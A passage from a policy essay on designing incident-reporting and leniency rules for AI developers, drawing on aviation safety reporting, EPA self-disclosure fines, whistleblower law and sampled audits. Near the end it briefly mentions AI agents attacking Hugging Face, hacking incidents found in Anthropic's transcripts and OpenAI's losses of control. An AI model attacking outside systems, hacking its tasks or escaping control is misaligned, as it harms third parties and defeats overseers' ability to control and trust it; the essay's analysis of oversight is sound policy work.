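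In 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to collect the reports instead. The FAA reasoned, in a passage NASA quotes, that this would keep reporters anonymous and so increase the flow of information. A rule reproduced in a NASA presentation (2021) stops the FAA from using the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. The programme now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*.

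Denmark's experience is closer to an experiment. In 1997 its freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. The next year the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (2007) by Christensen, who worked there. A new law in 2001 made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from prosecution. Reports from flight crews then rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark's account for an international conference. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002.

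The increase in reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same law made reporting compulsory and, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), made failure to report punishable by a fine. The earlier fall is stronger evidence because reporting was still voluntary when secrecy was lost, though it comes from a single country. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern more widely, with reports increasing greatly when a system becomes confidential and falling or stopping when courts threaten to expose the people who made them.

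It is harder to show that the extra reports made flying safer. Recorded runway incursions (unauthorised entries onto a runway) by Danish private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, but were down to nine in 2006. The authority had run a safety campaign, but without a comparison group, the fall can't be attributed to it, and the rise in 2003 may reflect better reporting. In the United States, government auditors found in 2004 that neither the FAA nor NASA had formally evaluated how well their programme worked.

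Aviation reporting systems protect individual pilots and controllers, who often share the danger they report. A company that hides a skipped test has different motives. The aviation evidence therefore supports protecting employees who speak up more than it supports forgiving their employers.

It also conflicts with keeping a public log. The Danish authority publishes only anonymised annual reports, and there are so few leading AI developers that readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described. As a compromise, the developer could send the authority a confidential report and enter only its hash in the public log on the same day. Outsiders couldn't read the report until the authority published it, but they could then check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

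### What polluters confessed to

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. Its fines have two parts, one that takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule and one that reflects how serious the violation was. The EPA waives the second part if the company found the violation through regular audits, reported it within 21 days and corrected it within 60. It waives three-quarters of that part if the company found the violation some other way. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

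By October 1999 about 670 organisations had reported their own violations to the EPA, which presented this as a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared these violations with those the EPA found through its usual enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17.0% of those the EPA found. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for the self-reported violations and $17,800 for the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. Of the 600 violations in an EPA newsletter, 511 were one telephone company's failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

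The design of the discount may explain this. A company that confesses still has to pay back what it saved by breaking the rule. With the same $250 million fine and 20% chance of detection, silence costs $50 million on average, so a company that saved $30 million would confess and one that saved $100 million would not. Paperwork violations save companies little, so they are cheap to admit. Pfaff and colleagues could not test this explanation because the EPA's data did not separate the repayment of savings from the rest of each fine. They also warn against waiving the repayment, since companies could then delay repairs, or even plan short violations and confess just in time.

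An AI authority that took back the whole gain would face the same problem. Developers would probably report many late entries but few skipped tests, because skipping a test can bring forward a valuable release. A higher chance of detection would help, but a bigger discount would weaken deterrence.

Studies disagree about whether inspections lead companies to confess. Those reviewed in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) mostly found that companies confess when they fear being caught. For example, facilities were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or prosecution. But *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that confessed with 551 whose violations came to light in other ways, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement affected whether companies confessed. The comparison may have missed an effect, because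 regulators had probably inspected many companies in the second group too.

Companies that reported their own violations behaved better afterwards, on average. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) started with 19,986 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had reported themselves. It matched each of the 688 with facilities in the same industry that had similar records of inspections and violations. Among facilities that had to publish data on toxic chemicals, accidental and other abnormal releases fell by 20% after self-reporting, relative to the matched facilities. The fall was 23% at facilities with clean records and 7% at those with poor records, though the 7% fall was not statistically significant.

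The matching makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but companies chose whether to confess, and they also supplied the data on releases. If the result carries over to AI, a confession is a good sign when the developer has a clean record, but it is a poor reason to relax checks on a developer with a history of failures.

### The case against leniency

Leniency can also shelter people who deserve punishment. A separate American programme lets airline employees report their own violations to their employer and the FAA without fear of reprisal. The Transportation Department's inspector general audited it after an FAA inspector complained that it had accepted a report about a fatal accident. The audit, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), led to a call for the FAA to make clear that the programme was not an amnesty.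 AIN's *DOT IG* (2009) quotes the audit's finding that poor guidance had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse".

The inspector general still thought the programme could be valuable, so this is an argument for clear limits. Denmark's law, for instance, gives no immunity for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. For AI, the obvious candidates for exclusion from immunity are false entries and failures that cause serious harm.

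A developer has no reason to admit a false entry if confessing won't reduce the penalty, even though the authority would want to know. It would be better to refuse immunity but still offer a modest discount. Suppose the full penalty for a false entry is $400 million and the chance of detection is 20%, so the expected cost of staying silent is $80 million. A developer that confesses could pay $70 million, which is less than that but more than the $49 million it would have paid for admitting the skipped test in the first place.

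### Companies that would rather not know

A developer can also avoid having problems to disclose by not looking for them. The brewer Coors carried out a costly audit of its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilt beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. The state sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the problem without the audit. Pfaff and colleagues point out that an audit also creates documents that a court can demand and employees can leak, so a company may decide it is safer not to do one.

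Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge let serious safety problems persist while companies formally followed procedures. Large AI developers also have many problems they could overlook. If an authority had fined Anthropic for each hacking incident the company found in its transcripts, Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to run its second, much larger search.

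An authority could reduce this problem by requiring certain searches and penalising developers that don't carry them out. It could then be more lenient about anything a developer found and promptly reported. In earlier work, Pfaff and Sanchirico similarly proposed lowering fines to the extent that a company's own audits help the regulator detect violations.

### How outsiders could find a missing entry

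Employees are the most likely people to know that a developer skipped a test. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from being punished for reporting a violation of the law or a catastrophic danger. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another department would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of statutes.

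If ten employees know about a skipped test and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Silence would then cost the developer $100 million in the running example, twice as much as before. The real chance of a report could be much lower, because colleagues influence one another and staff who own shares would lose money in a scandal. A developer could also lower it by telling fewer people.

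Mandatory incident reporting works better when more than one party has to report. In Denmark, both pilots and air traffic controllers must do so. If a controller makes a mistake and a pilot reports it, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting the same event within 72 hours. A controller who stays silent risks losing immunity, because they can't know whether the pilot will report.

AI law could copy this by requiring cloud providers, outside evaluators and companies that suffer an attack to report incidents too. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack by OpenAI's agents. California's Office of Emergency Services must already accept incident reports from the public, but only developers must file them, and SB 53's definition of an incident is narrow. Double reporting also can't reveal a skipped test that affected nobody outside the company.

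Access to internal data can reveal incidents that developers have not disclosed. OpenAI told California's investigators about far more losses of control than it had disclosed to the public. Anthropic found a hacking incident that its record had left out while preparing material for METR, so even the prospect of outside review can improve a record. The EU's AI Act goes further than voluntary review because the Commission can demand documents and fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer.

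An outside evaluator could check a random sample of the promised tests instead of reading everything. Suppose it picks one in five and always notices if a test it picked was skipped. A developer that skips one test has a 20% chance of being caught, but a developer that skips five has a chance of 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. This works only if the evaluator chooses the tests and sees the original computer records, because a developer that chose the tests or supplied a summary could steer the evaluator away from the tests it skipped.
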